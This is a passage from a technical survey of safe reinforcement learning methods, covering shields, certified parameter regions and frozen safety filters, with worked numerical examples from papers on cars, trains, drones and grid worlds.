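The remaining states form the winning region, from which the controller can always enforce safety. The shield permits an action if all its possible next states lie in this region. In "clear" the car may drive or brake, but in "close" it may only brake, even though driving can't cause a crash in the next step.

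Rules about time work the same way once the state includes a counter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The game for this small problem has 602 states.

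The paper proves that the specification holds as long as the real environment does only what the abstract model allows. If the environment does anything else, the construction counts the game as won, and the shield permits every action from then on. The paper also proves that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

A vague model therefore produces a cautious shield. Suppose braking always ends a slide on this road. If we delete "crashed" from the table entry for braking during a slide, the winning region then includes sliding, and the car may drive in "close". The classic shield can't change this way because the algorithm computes it before learning begins.

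### A new proof for each new shield

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, change the shield but keep the model fixed. Their method, REVEL, handles continuous states and actions. It has three parts:

- a neural network, which proposes actions;
- a simple shield, which uses a different linear formula for the action in each region of the state space;
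- an invariant set, which contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and which the system never leaves while the shield is in control.

At each step, REVEL uses a worst-case model to compute every state that the network's action could lead to. If all of these states lie in the invariant set, REVEL applies that action. Otherwise, it applies the shield's. Either way, the next state is in the invariant set, so the proof holds for any network weights.

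Training repeats a loop:

1. Train the network to imitate the current shield.
2. Improve the network with reinforcement learning, leaving the shield and the invariant set alone. These gradient steps need no new proof.
3. Fit a new shield that imitates the improved network, considering only shields that a verifier can prove safe. Then compute its invariant set.

The third step lets the network visit more states. The verifier computes the invariant set by tracing all the states the shield could reach from the start, rounding outwards to keep the computation simple, so the network is limited to roughly those states. Suppose a robot starts within the first metre of a corridor that has a drop at 10 m. If the first shield always backs up to the start, its invariant set covers only that first metre. If a later shield drives to the 5 m mark and stops, its set covers the first 5 m, and the network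 may use all of it.

The verifier never has to analyse the network. This was essential in 2020, when the best tools failed to verify any of the networks from these experiments within half an hour.

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated control problems and built each worst-case model by hand. Where the physics contained a sine, for example, they bounded the curve with straight lines above and below it. REVEL performed better than a shield that never changed on four of the ten problems, and by a wide margin on two. They also tested two learning methods without a worst-case guarantee, one that penalizes violations and one that limits expected violations. Each method violated the safety rules on eight problems, and the highest count was almost 10,000 violations per run.

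The repeated proofs take a long time. On a noisy two-dimensional road, updating the shield took about seven hours, while updating the network took 16 minutes. Shield updates took 87% of the training time on average for eight of the problems. For the other two, which have simple safety rules, shield updates took less than two minutes.

The worst-case model has to include everything the environment can do, and REVEL never revises it. If the model assumes weak brakes, every new shield is also designed for weak brakes, even if the real brakes are strong.

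### One proof with the numbers left open

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that learns about the environment without requiring a new proof. An expert writes the model with symbols for the unknown quantities and proves safety once, for all values that the stated assumptions allow. The shield then uses measurements taken during operation to bound these quantities.

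One of their examples is a train that must stop before the end of its assigned track. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the train actually accelerates at k·u + c, where k and c are unknown. Suppose k is at least k_low, c is at most c_high, and the hardest braking command is −B. The train can then slow down at a rate of at least

b = k_low·B − c_high.

At speed v, the vehicle needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop. The shield permits an action only if the vehicle will still have that much track left at the next control step.

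Suppose B = 1 m/s² and v = 20 m/s. If the only known bounds are k ≥ 0.6 and c ≤ 0.1, then b = 0.5 and the shield must reserve 400 m. If measurements later show that k ≥ 0.9 and c ≤ 0, then b = 0.9 and 222 m is enough, by the same proof.

The method requires that tighter bounds never make a safe state unsafe. In the car-following example, raising the headway factor did make a safe state unsafe.

The bounds come from noisy measurements and can be wrong. Suppose the train measures c while coasting, and the measurements have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². To keep the chance of error at one in a million, the shield sets c_high by adding about 0.48 m/s² to a single measurement, or about 0.10 m/s² to the average of 25. If the measurement or average underestimates c by more than this margin, c_high is below the true c. The train then brakes less strongly than the shield calculated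 and may run past the end of its track. The theorem is still correct, but its assumption that c is at most c_high is false in this case.

Feng and colleagues control this risk with a safety budget, a total failure probability that the designer sets in advance. Each new bound that relies on noisy data uses up part of the budget, and once it runs out, the shield keeps its current bounds. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of the system staying safe throughout the run is at least one minus the budget. The conformal threshold described earlier covered only a single action.

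A trained network can decide when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements. Its training can't break the guarantee, because the network never receives the measured values. If it did, it might take 20 measurements and keep the most favorable one. If each has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one gives a false bound is 64%. For the same reason, the shield must not reuse a measurement at a later control step.

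The guarantee also requires a model of the right form and independent noise with a known distribution. The simulations met these conditions. Their results include:

| Task | Return without a shield | Training crashes without a shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, updated bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 111 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on varied tracks, low sensor noise | 10.0 | 103 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
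| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 326 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 987 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither kind of shield allowed a crash, and updating the bounds recovered much or all of the lost performance. With fixed bounds, the robot could never learn where the bridge was, so it could not cross. The shield added at most 15% to the training time.

For most tasks, the allowed failure probability was one in ten million per episode. These probabilities add up over training, so the total for 4,000 episodes would be at most 0.04%. A crash count of zero is consistent with this bound, but confirming it would take far more episodes.

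### Weighing actions by their chance of being safe

The shields so far treat an action as either permitted or forbidden. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also covers models with probabilities. Its software computes each action's risk, the chance of an eventual violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

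Suppose braking fails to end a slide 10% of the time. Driving in "close" then has a 10% risk of a crash, so a 5% threshold blocks it and a 20% threshold permits it. But the controller may not behave as safely as possible afterwards. If it drives into a slide ten times, the chance of a crash is 65%, although each action met the 20% threshold.

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use no threshold. Their shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

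new probability of a = (probability that a is safe) · (old probability of a) / (probability that the old policy acts safely).

In their example, a detector reports an obstacle in front of a car with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Suppose also that steering towards an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking and doing nothing are safe:

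| Action | Old probability | Chance of being safe | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The chance of acting safely rises from 52% to 68%. This still leaves a 32% chance of a crash, although the car could brake. The formula is differentiable, so training can pass gradients through it. Yang and colleagues also add a loss term that penalizes the remaining danger. With enough training, the policy may brake much more often, but the shield does not force it to.

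Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the original, but the proof uses the shield's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a policy steers left or right with equal probability. The detector rates left as 90% safe and right as 10% safe, but left is actually 10% safe and right 90% safe. The shielded policy steers left 90% of the time, so its true chance of being safe is 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 18%, compared with 50% without the shield.

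Training could make such errors worse, because the gradient can also reach the network that detects obstacles, and a policy earns more reward if that network predicts less danger. The same incentive raised the offset c in the car-following example. The experiments used pretrained detectors with an accuracy above 99%. A designer can remove the incentive by keeping the detector's weights fixed while the policy trains.

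In three simulated games, the method halved violations compared with using no shield, and cut them by about a quarter compared with a shield that rejects actions outright. Many violations remained even with perfect sensors. In the racing game, where the sensors gave no information about the car's momentum, the rejecting shield led to 18% more violations than no shield.

Looking further ahead reduces violations but takes more computation time. In a version of Pacman, increasing the look-ahead from one step to three reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57. Evaluating the safety model took 0.01 seconds with one step, 0.66 with three and 27 with four.

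### A shield driven by a learned estimate of risk

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not use a given model. Each unsafe event has a cost, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit d. A discount factor γ, slightly below one, gives later costs less weight. A neural network, the critic, learns to estimate the lowest total cost still achievable after each action.

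The shield tracks the remaining cost budget. If the policy's choices would exceed that budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest. Suppose the remaining budget is 0.5, the policy always chooses an action with an expected cost of 1, and another action costs nothing. Ignoring the discount, the shield then picks each action half the time. A classic shield would block the costly action. ProSh allows it because its guarantee limits average cost and does not rule out individual violations.

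If the critic's error is at most Δ for every state and action, the expected cost can exceed the limit by a slack of

γΔ/(1 − γ).

A new error can enter at each step, so the slack in the shield's guarantee is the discounted sum γΔ + γ²Δ + γ³Δ + … = γΔ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's error. For Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is 0.0099/0.01 = 0.99, which is 99 times the critic's error. With γ = 0.999, the same error gives a slack of 9.99.

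The paper states this slack in a remark, but its theorems have larger constants. One theorem gives a slack of 2γΔ/(1 − γ), or 1.98 in this example, and another gives 2Δ/(1 − γ), or 2. The experiments used cost limits of 5 and 10, so a slack of 2 would be 40% or 20% of the limit. For a limit of 0.1, the same slack would make the guarantee useless. A designer who knows Δ can compensate by starting with a smaller budget, such as 3 for a limit of 5.

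In practice, nobody knows Δ for a neural network, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, including those never visited in training. The bound is weakest at the start of training, when the critic is least accurate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list conditions under which Δ shrinks to zero, such as exact learning on a finite table with enough exploration.

The test results are better than this worst case suggests. In two tasks with a speed limit, ProSh stayed below the cost limit throughout training. In two tasks that required circling inside a boundary, it stayed below the limit after the first few steps. In two navigation tasks with hazards, its average cost was near the limit, and some of the variation between runs went above it. Each result comes from three runs.

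### Shields built from experience

A program can also learn the entire model. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) train a world model that predicts how a latent state will change, like the one in the filter for the bag-lifting robot arm. Another network labels latent states as safe or unsafe. Before each action, the shield samples several possible futures and intervenes if too many contain an unsafe state. It then checks other actions and picks one at random if none looks safe.

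The shield looks only two to six steps ahead. In the icy-road example, a shield that looked one step ahead would permit driving in "close", because the next state is a slide, not a crash. The classic algorithm avoids this by removing sliding from the winning region.

He and colleagues say that their method loses the formal guarantees of earlier shields, and that safety depends on how closely the learned model matches the real environment. The agent also has to visit unsafe states to learn what they look like. On a fixed grid, the shielded agent entered unsafe squares 0.3 times per test episode, compared with 2.25 times without a shield. It still entered them 1,262 times during training, compared with 2,306 without a shield. On grids that changed from one episode to the next, the shield reduced unsafe entries during training only from 15,309 to 14,018. A shield with access to the actual simulator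 allowed none on either kind of grid.

An untrained shield may also label every state as unsafe, in which case the agent can't explore and never collects the data needed to fix the labels. He and colleagues therefore leave the shield off at first and turn it on gradually.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn a model with discrete states instead. Their program records sequences of actions and outcomes, merges situations that seem to lead to the same results, and computes a shield from the merged model with the classic algorithm. It regularly updates the model and the shield as new data arrive. Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions that the agent has never tried, because they resemble ones that ended badly.

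The winning region is correct for the learned model, but the classic guarantee needs a model that includes everything the environment can do. A model that agrees with all past data may still leave out a dangerous outcome that hasn't happened yet. Waga and colleagues also permit actions with unknown results, since blocking them would prevent the exploration that learning needs. They say they aim to reduce undesired events during training, and in their experiments the number fell significantly. On the icy road, such a shield could let the car drive into slides until one ended in a crash.

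## Keeping updates inside a certified parameter region

REVEL computes a new proof for every new shield, and a trained network needs a new check after any further training step. A designer can avoid this repetition by proving in advance that a whole region of parameter values is safe and keeping every update inside it. The car-following example had such a region for a single parameter, the rate coefficient p. Every value up to 1 was valid with brakes of 5 m/s², a steady front car and speeds up to 30 m/s. The region is much harder to find for thousands of weights.

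### Clipping an update

Suppose a controller has to brake in a certain dangerous state, and it brakes if the score w₁ − 2·w₂ is positive. Training has produced w = (3, 1), so the score is 1. If each weight changes by at most 0.3, the worst case is w = (2.7, 1.3), where the score is still 0.1. Every point in the box with w₁ from 2.7 to 3.3 and w₂ from 0.7 to 1.3 is therefore safe.

The next training step would set the weights to w = (2.5, 1.4). The score would then be −0.3, and the car would no longer brake. Clipping each weight to its range gives (2.7, 1.3), which preserves the property. The proof doesn't use the training data, the loss or the optimizer, so it holds for any update that ends with this clipping.

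The box also excludes many safe values. At (5, 2) the score is 1, the same as at the start, but clipping changes this proposal to (3.3, 1.3). The true boundary is the slanted line w₁ = 2·w₂, which the box can't match because its sides are parallel to the axes.

### Predictive control that must keep a plan

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, Zanon and Gros (2019) apply constrained updates to model predictive control (MPC), which, like the predictive safety filter, plans ahead at every step. Their planner uses a linear model and treats any error in the model's predictions as a disturbance w from a bounded set W.

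The plan must leave room for these disturbances. Suppose w is at most 0.1 and a feedback term halves any deviation from the plan at each step. The deviation is then at most 0.1 after one step and 0.15 after two, and never exceeds 0.2. The planner moves its limits inwards by these amounts. The plan must also end in a terminal set, where the feedback serves as the backup controller. Under these conditions, if a plan exists at the start and every disturbance lies in W, a plan exists at every later step.

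Zanon and Gros point out that this proof holds only while the parameters stay fixed. Learning may change the planner's cost, its model, the feedback and W, and all but the cost affect how much room the plan needs. If an update weakens the feedback so that deviations shrink by only 10% per step, the deviation can reach 1.0 instead of 0.2, and a state that had a plan before the update may have none afterwards.

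For example, a car drives at 10 m/s towards a wall 11 m away. If the planner assumes that the brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² in the worst case, the car needs 10 m to stop, so a plan exists. An update that lowers this figure to 4 m/s² raises the distance to 12.5 m, and no plan exists. The car would have been fine with either value from the start, because with the lower one it would have braked earlier. Zanon and Gros list three remedies:

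- Postpone the update until the machine is in a state that has a plan under the new parameters.
- Shorten the step. Going halfway, to 4.5 m/s², still requires 11.1 m, but a quarter of the step, to 4.75 m/s², requires only 10.5 m.
- Add the existence of a plan as a constraint in the learning problem.

With any of these remedies, a plan exists immediately after the update, and the theorem covers every later step. Unlike the box of weights, the permitted region changes as the machine moves. The check also covers only the machine's current state, so the designer has to check again after a restart from a different state. Zanon and Gros's simulations never produced an infeasible update, so they don't test the remedies.

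The parameters must also agree with the data. Each update solves

minimize ψ(θ) over θ, subject to H ≻ 0, P ≻ 0 and M·w ≤ m for every recorded w.

Here ψ is the learning loss, H and P are weights in the planner's cost and must be positive definite, and M and m describe the flat faces of W. The algorithm needs to store only the outermost recorded disturbances, which are the smallest and the largest if w is a single number. This is no longer enough if learning also changes the model's matrices, because every recorded disturbance then changes too.

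The smallest set that contains all the data usually has too many faces for fast planning. A simpler set that still contains the data must include extra space, and learning can place that space where it reduces performance least.

The remedies don't help when a new measurement falls outside W. If the car's brakes turn out to deliver only 4 m/s², keeping the old value of 5 would be wrong, but with the new value, no plan satisfies the constraints. In that case, Zanon and Gros relax the constraints with slack variables so that the controller still returns an action. They say safety is typically recovered quickly, but this car would hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

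No finite record can rule out a larger disturbance later, so their theorem guarantees only that the probability of a violation is at most 1 − η, where η is the probability, given the data, that W covers everything the system can do. They acknowledge that η is hard to compute in general.

Learning also requires the controller to try actions that its current policy wouldn't choose. It finds them by solving the same planning problem with a random term added to the cost, so the safety constraints still apply. A companion paper, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019), shows that hard constraints distort the statistics of this exploration and derives corrections for the gradient. The distortion affects how well the controller learns but doesn't make it unsafe.

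Some tuning methods have none of these protections. *Optimization of the Model Predictive Control Meta-Parameters Through Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that its method has no explicit mechanism to ensure that a plan always exists, and suggests that terminal constraints or a robust planner could be added.

### Estimating the safe region from past runs

A linear model can work poorly for a strongly nonlinear machine. Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri (2022), in *Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes*, therefore estimate the safe parameters directly from experience. After each run, they record the parameters and the worst constraint violation z, which is negative if the run was safe. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts z for untried parameters. If the prediction has mean μ and standard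 deviation σ, the update must satisfy

μ + q·σ ≤ 0,

with q = 1.64 for a required safety probability of 95%.

If μ = −0.3 and σ = 0.1, the left side is −0.14 and the update is allowed. With σ = 0.2, it is 0.03 and the update is rejected. If the algorithm finds no acceptable update, it lowers the required probability and tries again. At 90%, q is 1.28, and the update with σ = 0.2 is allowed. The algorithm is most likely to lower the probability early in training, when data are scarce. The method also assumes that only the parameters affect z, so every run has to start from the same state. The resulting region is an estimate, and its stated probability depends on the Gaussian process being a good model of z.

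### Robust safe gradient flow

Chen and colleagues use the constrained update for a different purpose. Their filter already keeps the robot safe by construction, since h is fixed and the simulated robot can move at any velocity. But the robot may still get stuck where the policy and the filter cancel each other, as described earlier.

Whether such a point traps the robot depends on the policy. Suppose the target is at the origin and a round obstacle of radius 1 m is centred 2 m to the east. The policy moves the robot west at a speed of k₁ times its eastward distance from the target, and north or south towards the target's latitude at k₂ times its north-south distance from the target. At the point 3 m due east of the target, on the far side of the obstacle, the policy drives the robot straight at the obstacle and the filter cancels the motion.

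If the robot is a small distance s to one side of this point, the curved edge deflects it outwards at a speed of 3·k₁·s, while the policy pulls it back at k₂·s. With k₁ = 1, the robot returns to the point and stays there if k₂ = 4, but slides round the obstacle and reaches the target if k₂ = 2. Without the obstacle, both policies would bring the robot to the target from anywhere. Chen and colleagues note that, for a linear policy and a single round obstacle, no choice of parameters removes the unwanted equilibrium; at best, it stops attracting trajectories.

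They train the policy to reduce such traps, but training could make the policy itself unstable. For a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with the policy u = −Kx, the policy is stable if and only if some positive definite matrix Q, with Y = KQ, makes

AQ + QAᵀ − BY − YᵀBᵀ

negative definite. Chen and colleagues train Q and Y instead of K, and express the matrix conditions as inequalities C_i(θ) ≤ 0 on determinants. Further inequalities keep the rate coefficient and the cost weights positive, as the filter's safety proof requires.

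An ordinary gradient step could violate these inequalities. Robust safe gradient flow instead chooses the next parameters θ⁺ by solving

minimize ∇L(θ)·(θ⁺ − θ) + ‖θ⁺ − θ‖²/(2δ),

subject to γδ·C_i(θ) + ∇C_i(θ)·(θ⁺ − θ) + ‖θ⁺ − θ‖²/(2δ) ≤ 0 for every i.

L is the loss, δ is the step size, and γ sets how fast the parameters may approach a constraint. Without the constraints, the solution would be the ordinary gradient step θ − δ·∇L.

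Take a policy with a single gain k that must stay at or above 0.1, so C = 0.1 − k. Let k = 0.5, δ = 0.5 and γ = 1, and suppose the loss has a gradient of 2. An ordinary step would lower k by 1, to −0.5, and make the policy unstable. If s is the change in k, the constraint reads

−0.2 − s + s² ≤ 0,

so k can fall by at most 0.17, to 0.33. The next step can lower it only to about 0.23, and k never drops below 0.1.

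The general proof requires a bound L_i on the curvature of each C_i. The constraint then implies

C_i(θ⁺) ≤ (1 − γδ)·C_i(θ) − ½(1/δ − L_i)·‖θ⁺ − θ‖².

If δ is smaller than both 1/γ and 1/L_i, and C_i starts at or below zero, it stays there. The proof doesn't require an accurate loss gradient. Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient from 512 simulated runs at a time, and an error in that estimate can slow learning but can't break the constraints. The proof does require a valid L_i, and determinants of larger matrices have bounded curvature only if the parameters stay in a bounded region.

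All three experiments use a point in a plane whose velocity is the action.

- Inside a disk, the untrained controller had two unwanted equilibria on the edge, one of which attracted trajectories. After training, neither was visible.
- With one round obstacle, an attracting equilibrium on its edge trapped some trajectories before training. Afterwards, all the plotted trajectories reached the target.
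- With the five obstacles mentioned earlier, some unwanted equilibria remained after training, but they no longer attracted trajectories.

In the third experiment, the filter combined the obstacles and the walls of the workspace into one function,

h = −(1/β)·log Σ_j exp(−β·h_j).

This value is never larger than the smallest h_j, so any error is on the cautious side. With β = 5, five obstacles and four walls, it is at most 0.44 below the smallest h_j.

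The theorem guarantees that the policy would be stable without the filter after every update. It doesn't guarantee that the filtered robot reaches its target, which Chen and colleagues checked only on sampled starting points. Their stability condition applies to linear systems with linear policies, and they leave nonlinear ones to future work.

### Intervals over the weights of a network

For a neural network, nobody can write down the safe region as a short list of inequalities. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for a box inside it. They define a locally invariant domain as a connected region T that contains the current weights and satisfies

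for all θ′ in T, E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ.

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, φ is a score such as the error, and E is the average over the data the network was trained for.

Interval arithmetic bounds the score for a whole box of weights at once. If a unit's input is 1 and its weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its output lies in the same range. Multiplying that output by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1 gives a value between 1.71 and 2.31. The calculation continues this way to the last layer. For a classifier, if the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no weights in the box can cause an error on that input. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network once.

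The search for a large box maximizes

size of T + λ·(δ − upper bound on the average error).

λ sets the penalty for violating the limit. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the sides of the box to raise this expression and adjusting λ, which should rise when the bound exceeds δ and fall when it doesn't. The printed update formulas have both signs reversed. Because accuracy has no useful gradient, the search uses a smooth substitute. A final calculation certifies the finished box using the true accuracy.

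The largest box isn't always the most useful. If the braking example had a third weight with no effect on the score, the search could stretch the box along that weight forever without giving training any useful freedom. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw something similar. Their box kept growing for 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that allowed the best learning of the next task came early. They therefore save several boxes and project each update onto the nearest one or the one that gives the lowest loss.

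Knowing something about the next task helps even more. In one test, researchers trained a network to recognize two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then two more. With a plain box, its accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to 39%. Using a small sample of the second pair to decide which weights to leave free raised it to 73%. These are averages over 15 runs, whose results varied widely.

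### What an average guarantees

A bound on average error is weak evidence of safety. If a controller faces 10,000 equally likely situations and ten of them are dangerous, it can be right 99.9% of the time and wrong in all ten.

Even the average is uncertain, because it comes from a finite sample. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the measured average to be below δ by

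√(log(1/β)/(2N)),

where N is the number of samples and β is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 samples and β = 5%, this margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the measured bound must be 6.1% or lower. The inequality applies only if the samples played no part in choosing the box. The printed algorithm computes the box from the same data that trained the network, so a designer should certify the finished box on fresh samples.

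In the full MNIST test, a small network learned five pairs of digits in turn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report accuracy competitive with methods that give no guarantee. Learning two pairs took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The search for the box accounted for 13 of the extra 27 seconds.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they trained a larger network on the first task and then updated only its final classifier. In one version of the test, accuracy was consistently higher than with the other methods, but the certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy those methods achieved. When the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far, every method performed poorly.

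The language-model experiments also changed only a classifier. Five commercial and open models turned text into lists of numbers, and a single trained layer used these numbers to detect hate speech. The researchers certified a box for that layer and then trained it on five other collections of text. They obtained non-trivial lower bounds on accuracy for the original collection, though this sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new ones. Updating the language model itself would change the layer's inputs and void the certificate.

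### Why deep networks get small boxes

As in the tilt example, interval arithmetic can combine worst cases that never occur together, and the bounds get looser with every layer. A small range for an early weight can become a wide range at the output, so the search has to keep the early layers almost fixed and allow most of the variation in the last ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that early layers can become effectively frozen in deep networks. A verifier with tighter bounds, such as the one Li and colleagues describe for barrier functions, could help but would take more computation.

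### Checking every dangerous state

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) replaces the average with a condition that must hold in every dangerous state. The method requires a finite list of states and actions, and a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state in the next step. A state is dangerous if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The policy is safe if its most probable action is safe in every dangerous state.

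The method searches for a box using the total probability that the policy gives to the safe actions, because the search needs a smooth quantity. If there are M safe actions in a state and their total probability exceeds M/(1 + M), the most probable action must be safe. For example, with two safe actions and a total above 2/3, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, and every unsafe action has a probability below 1/3. A lower total does not guarantee that the most probable action is safe. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 and an unsafe one has 0.39, the safe total is 0.61, but the policy picks the unsafe action.

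SafeAdapt uses interval arithmetic to find a box of weights in which the safe total stays above the threshold in every dangerous state. It then adapts the policy to a new task with reinforcement learning, clipping the weights to this box after every step. The theorem guarantees that the policy never picks an unsafe action in any state of the old task.

The main test is Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The agent first learned one arrangement of holes and then adapted to another. The comparison methods included unconstrained training and elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

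| Grid and method | Old task: dangerous states handled safely | Old task: safe runs | Old task: goal reached | New task: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 4×4, penalty | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 8×8, unconstrained | 49% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, penalty | 79% | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

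The penalty reduced forgetting but didn't prevent it. On the larger grid, SafeAdapt sometimes failed to learn the new task. Its 88% success rate probably means seven successes in eight runs, although the paper gives ten runs, which can't produce that figure.

In another grid world, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones. No method collected a poisoned apple in test runs on the old task, but after unconstrained training the policy still chose an unsafe action in 7% of the dangerous states. The tests missed this because they never reached those states. SafeAdapt chose a safe action in every dangerous state, but its certificate doesn't protect performance, and its average reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

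The guarantee also does not cover safety in the new task. An agent that has learned to avoid the old holes may fall into the new ones, both while it learns and afterwards. The guarantee covers only the most probable action, but learning algorithms usually sample actions according to their probabilities, so the designer would still need a shield to protect the agent during training in the old environment.

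The labels cover only one step ahead, so on the icy road they would permit driving in "close", as a one-step shield would. SafeAdapt also requires a safe action in every dangerous state, and the slide has none. As future work, Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield. The designer could then leave the slide out of the list, because the policy would never reach it.

### Several tasks in a row

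If a system has to remain safe on several tasks, each update must keep the weights inside every task's box, and the region the boxes share can shrink quickly. After the clipped update in the braking example, the weights are (2.7, 1.3), at a corner of the old box. If a second task allows each weight to change by up to 0.3 from this point, the two boxes share only the range from 2.7 to 3.0 for w₁ and from 1.0 to 1.3 for w₂, which is half of each weight's earlier range.

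Computing a new box for the old task around the current weights doesn't necessarily help. At (2.7, 1.3) the braking score is 0.1, so a new box could allow changes of only 0.033 per weight. A new box helps more if training has moved the weights away from the boundary. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute new boxes using stored data from earlier tasks. With 15,000 stored samples, their method outperformed an established replay method in the hardest MNIST setting. However, the designer must keep the old data and repeat the certification, which computing a single box in advance was meant to avoid.

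## Training a policy around a fixed filter

Repeated certification is unnecessary if training never touches the part of the system that carries the proof. A designer can verify one filter, freeze it, and train only the policy that proposes actions to it. The argument for this is short:

1. The filter's proof covers every action that a policy could propose.
2. Training changes only the proposals.
3. Therefore the proof survives any amount of training.

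The logic is sound, but the two premises aren't true of every machine.

### Checking the premises

A barrier filter that meets the conditions of the invariance theorem guarantees safety for any action the policy proposes, as long as the policy's output doesn't change too abruptly.

Learned filters offer weaker guarantees. The safety rates of FAITH, the humanoid robot's filter, apply to the policies it was tested with. The 2% bound that Mootz and colleagues computed assumes that new unsafe proposals come from the same distribution as the calibration data, and training the policy changes that distribution. The change may be for the worse, because if the filter wrongly accepts a fast, dangerous manoeuvre that earns a high reward, reinforcement learning will make the policy propose it more often.

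Training can also change more than the policy's proposed actions. In the camera-driven version of BarrierNet, it changes the position estimates that the filter relies on, so the designer has to give the filter its own estimator and freeze it along with the filter.

The policy also determines which states the machine visits, and the filter's model may be less accurate in some of them. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies for a small quadrotor around a predictive safety filter. The filter's proof requires a bound on the model's error over one time step. The largest error they recorded on the real drone was 0.127, but they attributed such values to outliers and set the bound at 0.052. The proof doesn't cover steps with an error above that bound, and training could make those steps more common.

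Every training episode must also start in a state from which the filter can keep the machine safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random starting state, check whether the filter can find a plan from it, and draw again if it can't.

### Does a fixed filter limit performance?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the best performance a policy can achieve. People often object that filters do lower it, and that they also hinder learning.

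Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. A filter is perfect, or least restrictive, if it always outputs a safe action and never changes a proposal that is already safe. The theorem has three parts:

- The system stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in the filtered one.
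- If training gets within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

With a perfect filter, the highest reward any policy can earn equals the reward of the best safe policy. The filter never changes the actions of a policy that always acts safely, so such a policy earns the same reward with or without it. The highest reward in the filtered environment is therefore at least that of the best safe policy. It can't be higher, because only safe actions reach the machine.

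The convergence result requires an environment whose rules don't change, and the filter counts as one of those rules. Training the filter too would change the rules, and the result would no longer apply, which is another reason to freeze the filter.

A more cautious filter can still keep the machine safe, but the policy can then converge to nothing better than the best behaviour the filter allows. The theorem doesn't quantify how much worse that is. In the car-following example with p = 0.1, the car can't hold 20 m/s once the gap drops below 76 m, no matter how the policy is trained.

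Most barrier filters are cautious in this sense even if h describes Ω* exactly, because they also limit how fast h may decrease. The discrete filter of Wabersich and colleagues has no such limit when s = 1. It then accepts every action that keeps the next state in its set, so it would be perfect if that set were Ω*.

Computing Ω* on a grid becomes impractical above about six state variables, so Oh and colleagues tested learned approximations. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a square wall. One filter used a learned safety score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely within a fixed time.

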